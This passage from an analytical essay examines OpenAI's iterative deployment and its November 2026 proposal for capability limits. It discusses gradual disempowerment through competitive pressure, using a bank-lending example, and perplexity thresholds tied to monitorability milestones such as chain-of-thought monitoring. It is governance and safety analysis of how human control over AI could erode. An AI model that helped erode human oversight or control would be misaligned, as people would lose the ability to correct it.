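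A company can still learn step by step internally if it has enough time with each model, but premise 4 (gradual release gives society time to adapt) then no longer applies. The few outside evaluators OpenAI has admitted are a partial substitute because they may notice a problem, but they cannot adapt on behalf of employers or legislatures.

### Control lost without a malfunction

An AI that does exactly what people ask could still leave them with less and less control. In his reply to the March 2025 post, Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI implicitly assumed AI would remain a "mere tool" that people direct and that has no independent role in society. He accepted that this was possible in theory but thought competition would make it almost impossible in practice, because people would do whatever worked best locally. He expected them to give goals to AIs that have none, turn AIs that aren't agents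 into agents, and remove the person in the loop once that person contributes nothing.

This might happen in bank lending, for example. At first, software recommends a decision on each loan and an employee makes it. After a year, the employee agrees with the software 99 per cent of the time, and the software is usually right when they disagree. A rival lets its software decide alone and answers customers in seconds, so the bank does the same. Later the bank lets the software set its lending policy too, since few of its managers still understand individual loans. Each decision is reasonable and could be reversed for a while, but after ten years nobody at the bank knows how to lend money without the software.

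Kulveit and colleagues made a more general version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They reasoned that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part in them. If AI can do these things more cheaply, institutions have less reason to do what people want, and people may have less power to make them. These changes could reinforce one another. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from companies run by AI has less need to please its voters, who then have less chance of getting laws passed to protect their jobs.

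This objection affects premise 5. OpenAI hopes that mistakes will be small enough to correct, and in this case each one is, but people may not see them as mistakes, and their combined effect may be too large to reverse. The learning loop depends on somebody noticing a failure, and a bank that makes better loans more cheaply has no failure to report. Iterative deployment could even make the problem worse, because a long record of releases without incidents gives people good reason to trust the next system with more responsibility.

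OpenAI's 2025 post listed three categories of failure: misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption. Mowshowitz thought it should have added, or at least highlighted, the tendency of local incentives to move decisions from people to AI. OpenAI could fairly answer that societal disruption covers this, but its examples were inequality, social tension, shifts in values, and authoritarian countries pulling ahead, and people are still in charge in all of them. The post did make human control a principle. OpenAI wanted people to be able to supervise AI "even in complex situations", and society to set broad bounds on what AI may do. But being able to supervise AI would not by itself stop a company from deciding that supervision was too expensive.

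In August 2026, Altman said that people should "deeply control the future" and that society and the model would evolve together, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). In early November he wrote that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence and that this requirement should "ultimately constrain AI progress", according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. He rejected a future in which people do whatever tasks AI systems consider worth rewarding.

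According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Altman also said that he and Brockman strongly disagreed with gradually handing control to AI. He did not want to be a Labrador, meaning something like a well-loved pet with no say in how it lives. He added that to prevent a handover, companies would have to account for competitive pressure and for accidental and deliberate transfers of control.

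With that last remark, Altman accepted most of Mowshowitz's diagnosis. But he describes what should happen without saying who would stop the bank from removing its employee. OpenAI itself sells agents that do people's work, and some customers buy them to involve fewer people. Slow adoption by courts, hospitals and large firms will probably protect human control for some time, as Narayanan and Kapoor's work suggests, but few people intend it as a safeguard, and competition erodes it.

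Laws could help more. A legislature could require a person to take responsibility for certain decisions, such as sentencing or the use of weapons, even where software would decide better. Voters could then debate which decisions should stay with people despite worse results. A developer cannot make that choice for them, however carefully it releases its models.

### The limits proposed in November 2026

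After presenting his data on perplexity, Pachocki proposed common limits that developers would commit to "not crossing" until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone", according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. One such milestone might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He wanted an industry standard to specify a first limit and what developers must achieve before going past it, and hoped the standard would eventually grow into a framework of successive limits. He also wanted shared rules for testing such models, and for trying to break their safety cases, before anyone used them.

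On 30 November Altman and Brockman adopted the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. OpenAI wanted to require safeguards before each capability threshold. It also wanted limits on how capable superintelligence could be relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Perplexity, which OpenAI called its "closest approximation of model IQ", would help define the thresholds alongside other evaluations. The condition for passing the first threshold would concern monitorability.

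The essay's two principles answer different objections. Requiring safeguards before each threshold addresses the one-shot problem and the weakness of evidence from earlier systems, because a developer would have to argue that its next system was controllable before building it. The limit relative to people addresses loss of control without a malfunction, because OpenAI's reason for the limit applies even to a perfectly aligned AI. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that he expected monitorability and alignment to limit progress in the near term. He thought society would soon afterwards have to decide how much smarter than people it was comfortable with AI becoming.

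The proposal lacks the details that would make it a rule. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to one that did not. Altman called it a high-level idea whose details would matter a great deal. That generality would be reasonable in a first proposal, but OpenAI had already suggested an annual limit on capability growth and an international inspector in 2023, three and a half years earlier. The earlier version was in some ways more specific, because it said what kind of body should do the checking.

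OpenAI's measure has problems too, and Pachocki listed several himself. Companies train on different data and test on different samples, so their scores are hard to compare. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and as models approach it, smaller improvements in score will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief also said that different labs' scores are not directly comparable, and researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out that a low score does not prove accuracy.

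The most serious difficulty is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Reasoning in writing doesn't lower a model's perplexity, although it has greatly increased what models can do. Mowshowitz noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores even though OpenAI released them almost three years apart, so nearly all of the company's progress between them came from later stages of training. A limit based on perplexity alone would have barely distinguished the two models. A company that reached the limit could stop pretraining and keep making its model more capable by other means. OpenAI refers to other evaluations to close this gap, and the limit would depend heavily on them.

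Mowshowitz still considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures, and wants OpenAI's rivals to publish their scores. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural thing to track. Publishing its own score put OpenAI at some disadvantage by giving competitors useful information about the company, so it was a better sign of sincerity than another statement of principles.

It is also unclear how anyone would compare a score with "people". OpenAI has published no human score, and a person's skill at guessing the next token of computer code would be a poor measure of human intelligence. OpenAI also has not explained what it means by growth in human abilities. If the phrase includes what people can do with AI tools, the limit will loosen whenever the tools improve, even if people don't understand the systems any better.

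The November proposal, like iterative deployment, would have developers advance in steps and use what they learn from one system to judge the next, and its limits would change with experience. But it reverses the order that OpenAI has usually defended. Under iterative deployment, a developer releases a system partly to find out how to make it and its successors safe. The proposal would require good evidence of safety before a developer builds any system beyond the threshold. The ceiling relative to people is stricter still, because it could stop a developer no matter how much it had learned about alignment.

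The proposal limits iterative deployment more than it extends it. OpenAI can go on releasing models and learning from them below the first threshold, but above it, release is no longer the main source of safety. This threshold is close to the line OpenAI drew in 2023 between ordinary systems and superintelligence, but its attitude to stopping has changed. In *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI argued that trying to stop the creation of superintelligence would be risky and difficult, and that developers therefore had to get it right. By November 2026, it said it would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control.

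How much this restrains OpenAI depends on the missing number for the first limit. If that limit is well below the scores of any model a company plans to train next year, it will change nothing for now. Meanwhile, if log-perplexity keeps falling by 0.156 a year, a company that starts negotiations with a model at 0.76 will have one near 0.60 after a year of talks, well past the range in which Pachocki already expects abilities he cannot name.
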